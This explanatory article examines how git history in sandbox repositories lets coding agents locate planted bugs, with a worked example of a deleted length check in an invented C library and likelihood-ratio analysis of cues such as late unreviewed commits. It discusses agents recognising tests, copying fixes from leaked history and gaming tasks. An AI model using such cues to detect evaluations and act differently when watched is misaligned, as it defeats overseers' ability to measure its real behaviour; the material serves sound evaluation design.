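# How Git History Exposes Flaws Planted in Test Repositories for AI Agents

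## What git records and how a flaw is planted

A coding agent is an AI model that can read files, run commands and edit code in a software project. Researchers who test or train such agents often plant a bug or a security vulnerability in a project and watch what the agent does with it. The planted flaw usually sits in a sandbox repository, a copy of a software project in an isolated environment. That copy often includes the project's history as well as its files. An agent that reads the history may see which lines the researchers changed, conclude that someone changed them deliberately, and suspect that the whole assignment is a test.

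The history comes from git, the program that most software projects use to keep track of changes to their code.

### Commits and their identifiers

A commit is one recorded change. According to Git's description of its data model, each commit holds a snapshot of every file in the project, the identifiers of its parent commits, an author and a committer with a time for each, and a message. An ordinary commit has one parent. The first commit in a project has none, and a merge, which joins separate lines of work, has two or more. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who wrote the change and the committer as the person who last applied it, so when a maintainer applies someone else's patch, the commit records both names.

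Git computes a commit's identifier by running its type and contents through a cryptographic hash, a function whose output changes completely when any part of the input changes. The contents include everything in the list above, so changing one letter of the message or moving a date by a second gives the commit a different identifier. They also include the parent's identifier, so changing a line in a commit from 2022 changes the identifiers of all the commits that follow it. Anyone who has the upstream, the public project from which the copy came, can find the divergence by comparing the two.

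The hash is not evidence that the names and dates are true. Git takes them from environment variables or from settings on the committer's machine, and uses the system's user name and hostname if it finds neither. Command-line options can override the author and the author's date. The names do not affect authentication, according to Git's manual page for the commit command.

A diff is the set of lines added and removed between two states of the code. Git stores snapshots rather than diffs, and computes a diff on request by comparing a commit's snapshot with its parent's. A planted flaw is therefore visible as a change only while the repository still holds both the clean snapshot and the flawed one.

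A branch is a movable name for the newest commit in a line of work, and a tag is a name that normally stays on one commit, such as a release. Git also keeps a reflog, a local log of where each branch has pointed, and deletes nothing that the reflog still leads to, so commits can remain in the repository even when no branch or tag leads to them. Cloning a repository over a network doesn't copy the reflog, but copying the whole directory into a container does.

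### What survives of a review

In many projects, someone else reviews a change before it goes in. The traces of that approval form the review trail, and git holds only some of them. On GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, a contributor opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge certain commits, and other people comment on it. A mirror clone, the fullest kind of copy, includes the files and their revision history, but other data needs a separate export, according to GitHub's *Backing up a repository*. Rewind's *Why git clone is not a backup solution* states that even a mirror clone leaves out issues, pull requests and comments, though the company has its own reasons to stress this.

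The history left in the copy depends on how the project merges pull requests. According to GitHub's *Pull request merges*, the default method keeps every commit from the pull request and adds a merge commit. Squashing combines the commits into one, with a default message that the person merging can edit. Rebasing adds the commits one by one without a merge commit and rewrites the committer information. GitHub's *New options for controlling the default commit message* (2022) describes a setting that puts the pull request's title and number on the first line of the message, and the number stays there however many times the repository is copied. Some projects also ask for a "Signed-off-by" line, but its meaning varies, and it may certify only that the committer has the right to submit the work.

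So a sandbox repository with no review comments is normal, but a commit with no pull request number stands out when the commits around it all have one.

### A deleted length check

Take an invented project called parcel, a public library written in C that reads binary records. It has six reader functions, one for each type of record. Each copies the record's payload into a buffer of 256 bytes, after checking that the payload fits. A builder (the person who prepares the sandbox repository) clones parcel and deletes the check from one of the six readers:

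```
-    if (len > sizeof(buf))
-        return ERR_TOO_LONG;
     memcpy(buf, src, len);
```

The library still compiles, and its tests still pass because none of them sends an oversized record. But a record with a payload of 4,000 bytes now overwrites memory beyond the end of the buffer, which an attacker could use to crash the program or worse. The builder commits the change under the message "Update reader.c". This is the insertion commit, the one that brings the planted flaw into the code. The builder then copies the directory into a container and asks an agent to audit the library for memory errors. The agent looks around and asks git for a short log, newest entry first:

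```
e41b7d0  2026-11-30  dev          Update reader.c
 src/reader.c | 2 --
 1 file changed, 2 deletions(-)

9c02fa6  2024-03-14  Ines Okafor  Support 64-bit timestamps (#214)
 CHANGELOG.md | 1 +
 src/reader.c | 9 ++++++---
 src/record.h | 4 ++--
 3 files changed, 9 insertions(+), 5 deletions(-)

7a5e3c8  2024-03-02  Tomas Lind   Check payload length in all readers (#212)
 CHANGELOG.md |  3 +++
 src/reader.c | 12 ++++++++++++
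 2 files changed, 15 insertions(+)
```

Four cues are visible here. The top entry is an isolated change, a commit that contains only the flaw. It deletes two lines from one file, with no changelog entry or related work. Planted flaws are often this small. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026) used an automated method to plant 1,034 vulnerabilities in real C and C++ projects; 1,025 of them changed a single file, and 944 changed a single contiguous block of lines.

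The commit's date and author are also out of place. Work on parcel stopped in March 2024, and the next commit came more than two and a half years later from "dev", a name that appears nowhere else in the log. It is also the only entry that doesn't end in a pull request number, so there is no sign that anyone reviewed it.

The remaining cue is a single defect in code that is otherwise too clean. Lind's commit added the check to all six readers, and five still have it. An agent could notice the gap from the source file alone and would need the log only to confirm that the sixth reader once had the check. Even together, the four cues may not prove that the flaw was planted, since a hurried maintainer returning to an old project could leave all of them.

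The example also contains an answer leak, meaning information in the environment that gives the agent the known fix. The parent commit still holds the deleted lines, and one command to revert e41b7d0 restores them. An agent could therefore complete the repair without understanding buffer overflows.

### What an agent might infer

Localisation means finding the change or lines that contain the flaw. An agent localises the flaw if it opens commit e41b7d0, sees the missing check and reports it. It can do this without considering whether someone planted the flaw or a developer deleted the check by accident.

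Plant recognition is the conclusion that somebody inserted the flaw on purpose, whether or not the agent suspects researchers. An agent might think "dev" is an intruder who gained access to a maintainer's account and warn the user, which would be sensible in real work.

Test recognition is the conclusion that the whole situation is an evaluation. An agent can reach it without knowing where the flaw is, for instance because the request sounds contrived or the project looks like a toy. Evidence for one of these inferences is therefore poor evidence for another. If an agent reads the log and restores the right two lines, the transcript demonstrates localisation but doesn't show whether the agent suspected anything.

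### Why builders plant flaws

One purpose of planting flaws is to train agents to repair code. Real vulnerabilities that come with a working build and a known fix are scarce because people have to discover and disclose them, then reconstruct the old environment. Planting removes that limit. In Lbath and colleagues' method, an AI agent makes an edit, such as removing a bounds check similar to the one in parcel. The edit counts only if the project's own tests still pass and an attack input triggers the flaw in the altered build but not in the original. Out of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 met those conditions. After training on another model's successful runs, an open model, Gemma 4 31B, repaired 72.7% of the real vulnerabilities in a benchmark called SEC-bench, up from 58.0%.

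Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a single model both to inject bugs, weakening the tests that would have caught them, and to repair them. The injecting role was rewarded most when the repairs succeeded sometimes but rarely. With a plain prompt, the injected bugs were superficial one-line edits, so the researchers told the model to remove larger pieces of code or undo historical changes. Training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks, by 10.4 points. The researchers discarded the old git history before each repair because the model could have found the answer there.

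Builders also plant flaws to measure how well agents handle bugs and vulnerabilities. A newly planted bug, unlike a historical one, has no public fix that a model may have seen in training. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESSGYM*, made 1,300 test cases by injecting bugs into six real Java projects. The agent is told the bug's type and location and has to write a test that exposes it; the best of six combinations of agent and model averaged 68.9%. Finding the bug through the git history would do little to spoil this task, because the agent already has the location. The original test that exposes the bug would spoil it, and the builders remove that test's contents beforehand. In the parcel audit, the whole task is to find the flaw, so locating it through the history would defeat the task's purpose. *SecProbe* (2026) instructs an AI reviewer to check planted weaknesses for realism, information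 leakage and whether an attacker could really exploit them before a task goes into use.

A test repository may be built to measure an agent's conduct more than its skill. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small repositories that each contain a right thing to do, a shortcut that looks finished, and a hidden check. In some scenarios, the user insists on something that the repository's documentation contradicts, and the test measures whether the agent mentions the contradiction. Several agents always did. Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned it in none of six replies when it ran in one agent program, OpenCode, and in three of six when it ran in another, Gemini CLI. Six replies per program is a small sample, but the difference suggests that the same model can behave differently depending on the program it runs in.

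### What exposure changes

Exposure can make a task easier than its builder intended. The clearest measurements come from benchmarks of real bugs, where an agent works on an old version of a project and the repository still contains the later commit that fixed the bug. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), pruning the later commits from SWE-Bench-Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 57.45% to 50.58%, while the rates of several other models barely changed. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) gives a similar comparison for eight models on 300 tasks. None scored higher after the clean-up, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8.0 points.

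*Hodoscope* (2026) reports a larger drop on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must reimplement code that has been removed from a project. The original code was still in the history. After the maintainers squashed that history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests there were only sixteen tasks. The smaller losses may therefore be only two tasks each, and chance could explain part of them.

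None of these figures comes from a planted flaw. In parcel, the answer is in the parent of the commit that inserted the flaw, whereas in SWE-Bench-Pro it was in a later commit. An agent can copy the answer in much the same way, but the size of the effect could well differ.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that a run still counts as a success if it relied on the git history. A model trained on such runs learns to copy fixes instead of reasoning about the bug.

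Exposure can also change how an agent behaves, which matters most to a builder who wants to observe that behavior. In an announcement about its auditing tool Petri, Anthropic reports that models can often tell from artificial details that they are in a test, and that researchers then no longer see how the model behaves in general. Exposure does not always have this effect. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use. When a judge model compared each audit transcript with a real one, the rate at which it mistook the audit for the real one rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The agents gamed their tasks at about the same rate as before.

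## What each cue can prove

The commit that deletes parcel's length check is evidence of planting only to the extent that planted flaws come with such commits more often than ordinary flaws do. If ordinary bugs also usually arrived in late, unreviewed, two-line commits, an agent could use the log to find the bug but would learn almost nothing about whether someone introduced it deliberately.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

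The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of seeing a cue if someone planted the flaw, divided by the probability of seeing it if the flaw is an ordinary bug. A cue with a ratio of 1 is useless for telling the two apart, however strange it looks. Otherwise the ratio changes the odds like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a flaw was planted, before the agent considers the cue. In a hypothetical example, an agent meets 1,000 flaws, 100 of them planted, so the prior odds are 1 to 9.

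| | 100 planted flaws | 900 ordinary flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated small diff | 80 | 180 |
| No sign of review | 90 | 135 |
| Both, if the cues are independent | 72 | 27 |
| Both, if small changes often skip review | 72 | 81 |

The isolated diff has a ratio of 4 (80% against 20%), and the missing review has a ratio of 6 (90% against 15%). The cues are independent if, within each group, small changes are as likely as large ones to lack a review. If so, the ratios multiply to 24, and the odds of planting become 24 to 9, a probability of about 73%.

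In the last row, developers of ordinary code often skip review for small changes. Each cue is as common as before, but three times as many ordinary flaws now have both cues. The joint ratio drops to 8, the odds to 8 to 9, and the probability to about 47%. An agent that multiplied the separate ratios would conclude that the flaw was probably planted, even though the probability is slightly below half.

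The ratio also depends on what the agent is trying to determine. For plant recognition, as in the table, the agent compares planted flaws with ordinary ones. For localisation, it compares the flawed commit with all the harmless commits in the same repository. For test recognition, it compares tests with real assignments. A cue can have a high ratio in one comparison and a ratio near 1 in another.

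### Cues with a common cause

Small changes and missing reviews may tend to overlap. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, examined updates to popular open-source packages. In projects that reviewed nearly everything, the unreviewed changes they noticed were mostly edits to configuration or documentation, or copies of commits already reviewed on another branch. The history of the Go programming language has an example, quoted in research!rsc's *Go's Version Control History* (2022). In July 2008 a developer submitted a reviewed commit and then, an hour later, an unreviewed one that replaced a single line and had the message "change date".

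Dependence can also make a pair of cues stronger than the product of their ratios. Imtiaz and Williams note that maintainers tend to review outsiders' contributions but not one another's. In such a project an unfamiliar author and a missing review should rarely occur together, so a commit with both is more unusual than the separate rates suggest. But suppose that "dev" in parcel's log is Ines Okafor, who came back after two and a half years and never set her name in Git on her new laptop. That would explain the late date, the unfamiliar author and the missing pull request number, so the three cues together should count for little more than one.

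Simple tools for spotting suspicious commits can count one action as several pieces of evidence. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector built on the principle that no single factor is enough. The detector checks each commit against a set of rules and flags it when the share of broken rules passes a threshold. But a developer who updates the project's dependencies for the first time can break two rules, one about unfamiliar files and one about sensitive files. In Angular.js, a web framework with no known malicious commits, 71% of the flagged commits broke both rules, and most were routine maintenance.

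The same case shows that a cue can be much more useful for localisation than for plant recognition. The detector flagged 34 of Angular.js's 8,978 commits. If a builder had added one commit containing a planted flaw and the detector had flagged that too, an agent looking for the flaw would have 35 commits to read instead of nearly 9,000. But each flagged commit would have only a 1 in 35 chance of being the planted one.

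### An isolated diff

An isolated diff makes a flaw much easier to locate. An agent that opens commit e41b7d0 has only two lines to consider, with no unrelated changes around them. But the same kind of search also works on ordinary bugs. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) gave an agent the commit that fixed a bug and asked which earlier commit had introduced it. The agent picked short strings out of the fix and searched the candidate commits for them. On Linux kernel bugs, it achieved an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. F1 accounts for both missed commits and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

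An auditing agent usually has no fix to start from. When Risse and Böhme withheld the fix's message and diff from a related version of their agent, its score fell to 0.48. A flaw planted in its own commit makes up for some of this loss, because reversing that commit's diff gives the fix.

The cue is much weaker for recognizing planted flaws, because most ordinary bugs also have an introducing commit. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) describes exceptions that come from outside the project, such as an error in another program's interface, and that no commit in the project introduced. Other bugs build up over several commits. For these, *LLMBisect* (2025), which uses language models to trace kernel bugs, treats the last contributing commit as the culprit, because the bug can first be triggered then. If, say, 95% of ordinary bugs and all planted ones have an identifiable introducing commit,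 finding one gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05.

The commit contains nothing else, which might raise the ratio. Ordinary bugs are often side effects of something a developer wanted. In one kernel bug that *LLMBisect* analyses, the introducing commit added a timer that could start again while the system was shutting the connection down. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) cites a 2005 finding that buggy commits touch roughly three times as many files as others. A commit that removes a safety check and does nothing useful doesn't fit that pattern well.

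Still, small harmful commits can have innocent explanations. A developer may delete a check believing that the caller already performs it. Squash merging can also make a change look more abrupt than it was. *The Ground Is Shifting* (Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu, 2026) describes how it erases the failed attempts, debugging and reviewers' corrections, leaving one finished change under one author and one date. But squashing tends to produce larger commits, so a two-line commit may stand out more in a project that squashes everything.

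Some planted flaws arrive alongside other changes. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), a method called BugPilot produces bugs by adding features, which should leave a diff much like one from an honest mistake. A diff that contains only the flaw is very weak evidence by itself that a repository is a test, because a careless maintainer or an intruder could have made the same commit in a real project.

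### Implausible dates and authors

Some commit dates are impossible. In *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data*, Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2022) searched about 54 million commits for dates that were far too old, in the future, or earlier than those of the parent commits. They found small proportions of all three, usually with an ordinary explanation. Many of the oldest dates were 1 January 1970, the date a computer displays for a time of zero. Of the too-old commits whose messages they could check, 90% had the tag of git-svn, a tool for working with projects kept in the older system Subversion.

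Commits dated before their parents were usually less than a day earlier, which suggests a wrong clock or time zone. In one project, a commit made on GitHub's website at 5:56 p.m. followed a parent dated 6:39 p.m., apparently because the clock on the developer's computer was wrong. Review tools that rewrite commits also caused some of the out-of-order dates.

Impossible commit dates may be weak evidence of a planted flaw, even though they are rare. A builder with a correct clock who commits a flaw in the normal way doesn't produce one, so these dates may be about as rare in test repositories as in ordinary ones, which would put the likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio rises only if builders often set dates by hand and get them wrong.

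The date in parcel's log is possible but out of place, because it falls two and a half years after the previous commit. Builders working on a dormant project will often leave such a gap, but maintainers who return to one will too. How strongly the gap suggests a planted flaw therefore depends on how often maintainers return to dormant projects.

A mismatch between a commit's author date and committer date doesn't prove that a builder faked the author date. Overriding only the author date can create a mismatch, but so can a rebase, which keeps each author date and resets each committer date to the current time (*Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, 2022). According to Microsoft's *git dates*, the log command displays the author date by default, so an agent has to request the committer date. The time when a commit reached the server would be more informative, but the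 local repository doesn't store it.

A difference from the upstream's identifiers is also ambiguous, because the upstream may have replaced its published history (a force-push) after someone copied it. Mockus (2026), in *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, found force-pushes in about a quarter of 78 million repositories.

Names are no more reliable as evidence than dates. An unfamiliar author may be a bot, a shared account or a regular contributor on a new machine. Commits whose author and committer differ are routine in the Linux kernel, where developers send patches by email. A cryptographic signature would tie a commit to the holder of a private key, but *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95.4% of users in its sample of important projects had never signed a commit. An unsigned commit is therefore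 unremarkable unless all the commits around it are signed.

Even invented metadata doesn't prove that someone planted a flaw. The first commit in Go's repository is dated July 1972, decades before the language existed, and names Brian Kernighan as its author. research!rsc explains that it is one of four fake commits added as a joke during a conversion between version-control systems in 2009. The four commits trace the history of the "hello, world" program and include review tags from a system that didn't exist at the time. An agent that correctly identified the author, date and review as false would still be wrong to infer sabotage.

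For localisation, an odd date or author is only a reason to open a commit. A late commit by an unfamiliar author gives moderate support to plant recognition, though an intruder could have made it as well as a researcher. If the commit is only hours older than the agent's session, the date may also suggest a test, because a builder might have just prepared the repository. But people also ask for audits because something has just changed.

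### A missing review trail

Imtiaz and Williams counted a commit as reviewed if GitHub had a record of a review, if different accounts had opened and merged the pull request, if the author and committer were different accounts, or if an outside review tool had left a record. More than nine in ten of the commits they classed as reviewed qualified through GitHub's review or merge records. Those records aren't stored in the repository, so an agent in a sandbox can see only traces such as a pull request number, a line naming a reviewer, or a committer who differs from the author.

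The absence of these traces is stronger evidence in projects where most commits have them. Suppose that 90% of planted flaws have no sign of review. In a project where only 5% of ordinary flaws lack one, the cue has a ratio of 18. In a one-person project where 95% lack one, the ratio is slightly below 1, and the cue provides almost no evidence. These figures are again invented, but real projects also differ widely. Imtiaz and Williams found that package updates tended to have either very high or very low review coverage. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) reports that only about a third of packages on the npm and PyPI registries showed any review practices. An agent should therefore compare a commit with nearby commits in the same project rather than with ideal practice.

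Comparing a commit with its neighbours can also mislead. When Go moved to git in December 2014, developers made a few unreviewed commits between the last entries from the old review system and the first from the new one. One deleted a 140-line file that the project no longer needed. An agent comparing that commit with the reviewed ones on either side would mistake the change of tools for a sudden lapse in review.

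A missing review does little to help an agent find the flaw unless nearly every other change has a review trail. It can help the agent recognise that the flaw was planted if the project is strict about review, particularly when the change also comes from an unfamiliar author. It is almost no help in recognising that the repository is a test, since copies of real repositories lack review comments too.

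A reference to a pull request or issue in a commit can lower the odds that a flaw was planted. Half of the commits flagged in Angular.js referred to a merged pull request or an issue, and Gonzalez and colleagues found these references very helpful for understanding the developers' intent. An offline agent learns less from them because it can see the number but can't open the discussion.

### One defect in clean code

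The contrast between parcel's one unchecked reader and the other five is excellent evidence of where the defect is, but it is much less useful for deciding how the defect arose, because programmers often copy a function and forget a line in one of the copies. In parcel, only the log rules out that kind of mistake.

A single defect in an otherwise careful project could be a planted flaw or an ordinary bug. A small, well-tested library is likely to have only a few isolated bugs, because its developers have already found most of them. The agent may also have found only one defect because it stopped looking after the first. Passing tests don't distinguish planted flaws from ordinary bugs either. Builders such as Lbath and colleagues keep a planted flaw only if the project's tests still pass, but an ordinary bug that has survived in a tested project has usually passed them too.

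The kind of defect might reveal more than the number of defects. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compares several sets of training tasks and finds that SWE-smith, whose makers had language models inject the bugs, is heavily skewed towards logic errors. Bugs in real projects are more varied, and include functions that call one another incorrectly and parts of a program that hold inconsistent information about its current state. If builders favour certain bugs, an agent could learn to associate those bugs with planting. A single logic error would still be weak evidence, because developers often make them too.

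Cleanliness is more relevant to whether a model recognizes a test, and judge models do call some test environments "too clean". A project with no abandoned code, no arguments in its comments and one neat vulnerability looks like an exercise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. Suspicion of the task may be unavoidable, and it does less harm if the same tasks occur in real use and arouse the same suspicion there. Unnatural cleanliness comes from the environment, so a builder can reduce it. However, a real library that happens to be clean could arouse the same suspicion.

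### The prior an agent brings

The same cues can justify different conclusions for readers with different prior odds. If a human reviewer of real projects believes that one flaw in a thousand is deliberate, the joint ratio of 8 from the table raises the probability of planting to only about 0.8%. For an agent that starts from even odds, the same evidence raises it to 89%.

An agent may well start with a higher estimate than a human reviewer that a flaw was planted, because of its training. This is an inference from how developers train such models, not a finding about what the models believe. A reviewer may go a whole career without meeting a flaw planted as an exercise, while a coding model may work through a great many sandbox repositories before anyone uses it. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 training tasks and a pipeline that synthesises bugs to increase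 the supply. SWE-smith has 50,000 tasks from only 128 repositories, nearly 400 each, so a model trained on all of them would see the same projects repeatedly, with something different broken each time.

Many sandbox flaws are not planted. *SWE-Universe* (2026) provides 807,693 tasks built from real pull requests in more than 52,000 repositories. The agent has to make a change that real developers once made, and those developers usually introduced any bug involved by accident. Heavy training on such tasks could raise an agent's prior that it is in a sandbox repository much more than its prior that a flaw was planted.

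It is also uncertain whether training gives agents any expectation about where flaws come from. Training usually rewards a repair that passes the tests, which an agent can produce without working out who caused the bug. Wei and colleagues removed the old history before each repair, so their model could not learn what an insertion commit looks like. Training might instead teach agents the cruder expectation that every assignment contains one defect and a hidden test for it.

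An agent that acquires a high prior may be accurate in training and badly wrong in use. Suppose the agent with even odds moves to ordinary maintenance work, where the reviewer's prior of one in a thousand is correct. When a flaw had both cues, the agent would be 89% sure it was planted, but fewer than one in a hundred such flaws would be planted.

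## What ordinary and malicious commits look like in real repositories

Figures from studies of real histories can replace some of the invented percentages in the example of 1,000 flaws. The study closest to an agent's task presents Anomalicious, the rule-based detector that flagged 34 commits in Angular.js. Gonzalez and colleagues designed it to find malicious commits without reading any code, using only the commit log and GitHub's metadata about the repository, such as the age of an author's account.

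### How Anomalicious works

The detector computes five factors for each commit. The first is the size of the change. The detector takes seven counts, including lines added, lines removed and files renamed, and looks for values more than two standard deviations from the average for the repository or the author. The second is whether the commit touches "sensitive" files, which by default are build scripts, configuration files and binaries, because an attacker can use those to take over a build. The third is whether the author has worked on the changed files before, and the fourth is whether the commit belongs to a pull request that the maintainers rejected. The fifth is trust in the author, which depends partly on the number of earlier commits and the share of them made on a single day.

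Seven yes-or-no rules apply these factors. Distrust of the author breaks only one rule, so being new isn't enough to set off an alarm.

Under these rules, the detector would probably miss the commit that planted the flaw in parcel. "dev" is a new author with a single commit, which breaks the rule about trust. But reader.c is ordinary source code, so it isn't on the sensitive list, and a deletion of two lines is not an outlier. The rules about unfamiliar files don't apply to an author's first commit. The commit also adds no files and has no rejected pull request. One broken rule out of seven is about 14%, which is below the lower of the two thresholds in the experiments, 33%.

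### One insertion commit among 400

Gonzalez and colleagues first tested eight configurations of the detector on 100 repositories of npm packages, each with at least 100 commits and no known malicious ones. They kept the configuration that flagged the fewest commits. It flagged under 1% of commits in 56 of the repositories and under 5% in all but one. They then ran the detector on 15 repositories that each contained a known malicious commit, and it flagged that commit in eight of them (53.33%).

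Together, the two results suggest an easy search. If a sandbox repository has 400 commits and one of them is the insertion commit, then at a rate of 1% the agent would have about four commits to inspect, with a roughly even chance that the insertion commit is among them.

The two results come from different settings, though. For the second experiment, the researchers lowered the threshold from half of the rules to a third, and the detector flagged many more harmless commits. Across the 15 repositories, it flagged 114 of 2,347 commits, or 4.9%. At that rate, it would flag about 19 out of 400 commits.

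| | Flagged out of 400 | Chance that the insertion commit is among them | Chance that any one flagged commit is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from both experiments | 4 | 53% | 13% |
| Second experiment only | 19 | 53% | 3% |

The second row is the fairer estimate. As in Angular.js, the detector is more useful for locating the commit that inserted a flaw than for recognising that the flaw was planted. Nineteen commits picked at random would include the insertion commit only about 5% of the time.

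The 53% detection rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 15 cases. Even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 27% and 79%. They aren't independent, because 13 of the repositories had the same malware, Octopus Scanner, which spreads through projects made with the NetBeans programming tool by altering a build file and adding a file called cache.dat. All eight commits that the detector caught touched sensitive files. Twelve of the repositories had fewer than 100 commits. In seven, the malicious commit was the first one, because someone had copied a project, infected it and started a new repository, so there was no earlier history to compare the commit with.

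The two repositories without Octopus Scanner are more like the projects that builders use. In event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, the owner had given a contributor extra privileges, and in September 2018 that contributor added a malicious dependency under the message "add flat map". The detector classed the contributor as trusted but flagged the commit because it touched four files, compared with the contributor's average of 1.69, and two of the four were package manifests. The detector also flagged ten other commits in event-stream, and Gonzalez and colleagues found nothing suspicious in any of them.

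The other repository was minimap, an add-on for a text editor. An employee of Kite, a company that made a code-completion tool, had added advertising to it. The detector missed the commit that added the advertising and flagged 72 others.

A missing length check in a source file has little in common with any of these attacks, so the 53% is a poor estimate of how often the same rules would find a planted flaw. The parcel example suggests the real figure could be much lower.

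### Dates and rewritten histories

Impossible dates, which Anomalicious doesn't check for, are rare in git. Three of the datasets that Flint and colleagues searched came from GitHub and together held about 39.7 million commits. Of these, 3,638 had dates before November 1990, 15 had dates in the future, and 28,509 (about 7 in 10,000) had dates earlier than a parent commit's.

At the average rate, a repository of 400 commits would have about 0.3 commits dated before their parents, but fewer than one project in a hundred had any, while two Python projects had more than 3,300 each. Even one such commit is therefore unusual in an otherwise orderly log, though a wrong clock is still a more likely cause than someone constructing a test repository.

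Some commits that appear to be older than their parents are false alarms. The study extends Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2021), *Escaping the Time Pit*, which covered only Java projects. For the extended version, the researchers first listed each Java project's commits in a single sequence and flagged any commit dated earlier than the one before it. They could check 18,379 of the flagged commits against their real parents, and only 13,611 were older than a parent. In a project with several branches, the previous entry in the list may not be the commit's parent, so an agent that reads a flat log can also flag commits wrongly.

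None of these counts includes forged dates that look plausible, and it is unclear how often people forge them. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) relies on commit dates because earlier studies treat forgery as marginal, but that is an assumption rather than a count.

People change recorded names and dates for ordinary reasons. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared successive copies of 111 million repositories in Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. If a commit was in one copy and missing from the next, someone had altered the history. The study found altered histories in 1.22 million repositories, or 1.1%. The rate was 3.3% among projects with at least 1,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

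In 13.3% of the commits that someone had altered directly, only the metadata had changed. About two thirds of those had a new author date and more than half had a new author. Many of these changes probably came from harmless operations such as a rebase.

The 1.1% is a minimum because the archive misses any rewrite that happens between two visits. Mockus counted force-pushes in about a quarter of repositories, which suggests that rewriting is much more common. An agent usually can't see a rewrite without an older copy to compare with.

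### The commits that introduce vulnerabilities

An insertion commit usually adds a whole flaw at once, while ordinary vulnerabilities often build up more slowly. *When a Patch Goes Bad* (Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache HTTP server back to the commits that contributed to them. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues) later did similar work on 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects and found that, on average, at least four commits had contributed to each one. Most of the contributions came from developers with a high workload, often during maintenance such as fixing other bugs. Half of the vulnerabilities stayed in the code for at least 511 days.

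Parcel's flaw is an ordinary one. Developers mostly fixed the vulnerabilities in the study by adding checks on input, and restoring a length check would fix Parcel's. The way the flaw was introduced is less ordinary, because all of it came in one commit from an author with no other work in the project.

Estimates of how unusual a single-commit flaw is depend on how accurately researchers can trace vulnerabilities to commits. Iannone and colleagues used git to find the commits that last changed the lines each fix deleted. When a fix only added lines, they traced the neighbouring lines instead. This produced 17,239 links between vulnerabilities and commits, about 4.7 per vulnerability. They checked a sample of 376 links by hand and judged 68% correct. If the same share holds for all the links, about 3.2 contributing commits remain per vulnerability.

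That average is still more than one, but we can't tell from an average how many vulnerabilities came from a single commit. If half of them did, finding that a flaw was introduced in a single commit would at most double the odds that it was planted.

Other tracing methods also return many wrong commits. *Back to the Roots* (Hinrichs, Iannone and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 of them on Java projects, and none had a precision above 0.60, so at least two in five of the commits each method returned were wrong. Combining the methods with machine learning raised precision to 0.80. If the wrong commits are mostly ordinary ones, counting them as vulnerable makes vulnerable and ordinary commits look more alike than they are, so the real differences in size or authorship could be larger than the published ones.

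Language models can trace vulnerabilities to the commits that introduced them more accurately than older methods, but their accuracy depends heavily on how they search. Given the fixes for 200 Linux vulnerabilities, *LLMBisect* identified the introducing commit in 91% of cases, against 51% for the best older method on the same set. A simpler version was right in only 30.5% of cases. It searched backwards through the commits that had changed the repaired function and stopped at the first one the model flagged, which was often harmless. The full system had the model examine every candidate and then compare the suspicious ones side by side.

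An agent that reads back through a log and stops at the first plausible culprit could go wrong in the same way. In parcel it would happen to find the right commit, because the insertion commit is at the top of the log.

### How much code goes in without review

Unreviewed code is normal in many popular packages. Imtiaz and Williams measured what share of the changed code had been reviewed in each of 24,610 updates to 3,200 heavily downloaded packages.

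| Registry | Median share of changes reviewed | Updates with no review | Updates fully reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 52.7% | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 32.9% | 14.5% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 31.0% | 31.3% | 5.1% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 5.9% | 48.9% | 1.2% |
| All four | 27.2% | 36.5% | 11.0% |

The npm figures may be too low, because many npm packages contain generated code that the researchers' tool couldn't trace to a commit. Even so, the registries differ widely, though review depends more on the package than on the registry. In 9.0% of packages, every update was fully reviewed, while 29.7% had no review in any update.

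These rates cover all changes, so they suit localisation. For plant recognition, an agent would need to know how often ordinary flaws went in without review, which the study didn't measure. That rate could well be higher than the rate for all changes if review catches some flaws before they go in.

In some projects, almost every commit can be traced to a public record. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) compares 30,396 Linux kernel commits with the patches on public mailing lists and matches about 96% of them, leaving 1,240 unmatched. An unmatched commit stands out in such a project, but it may be benign. The paper searches the unmatched commits for vulnerability fixes that developers had kept off the lists. An offline agent couldn't make this comparison.

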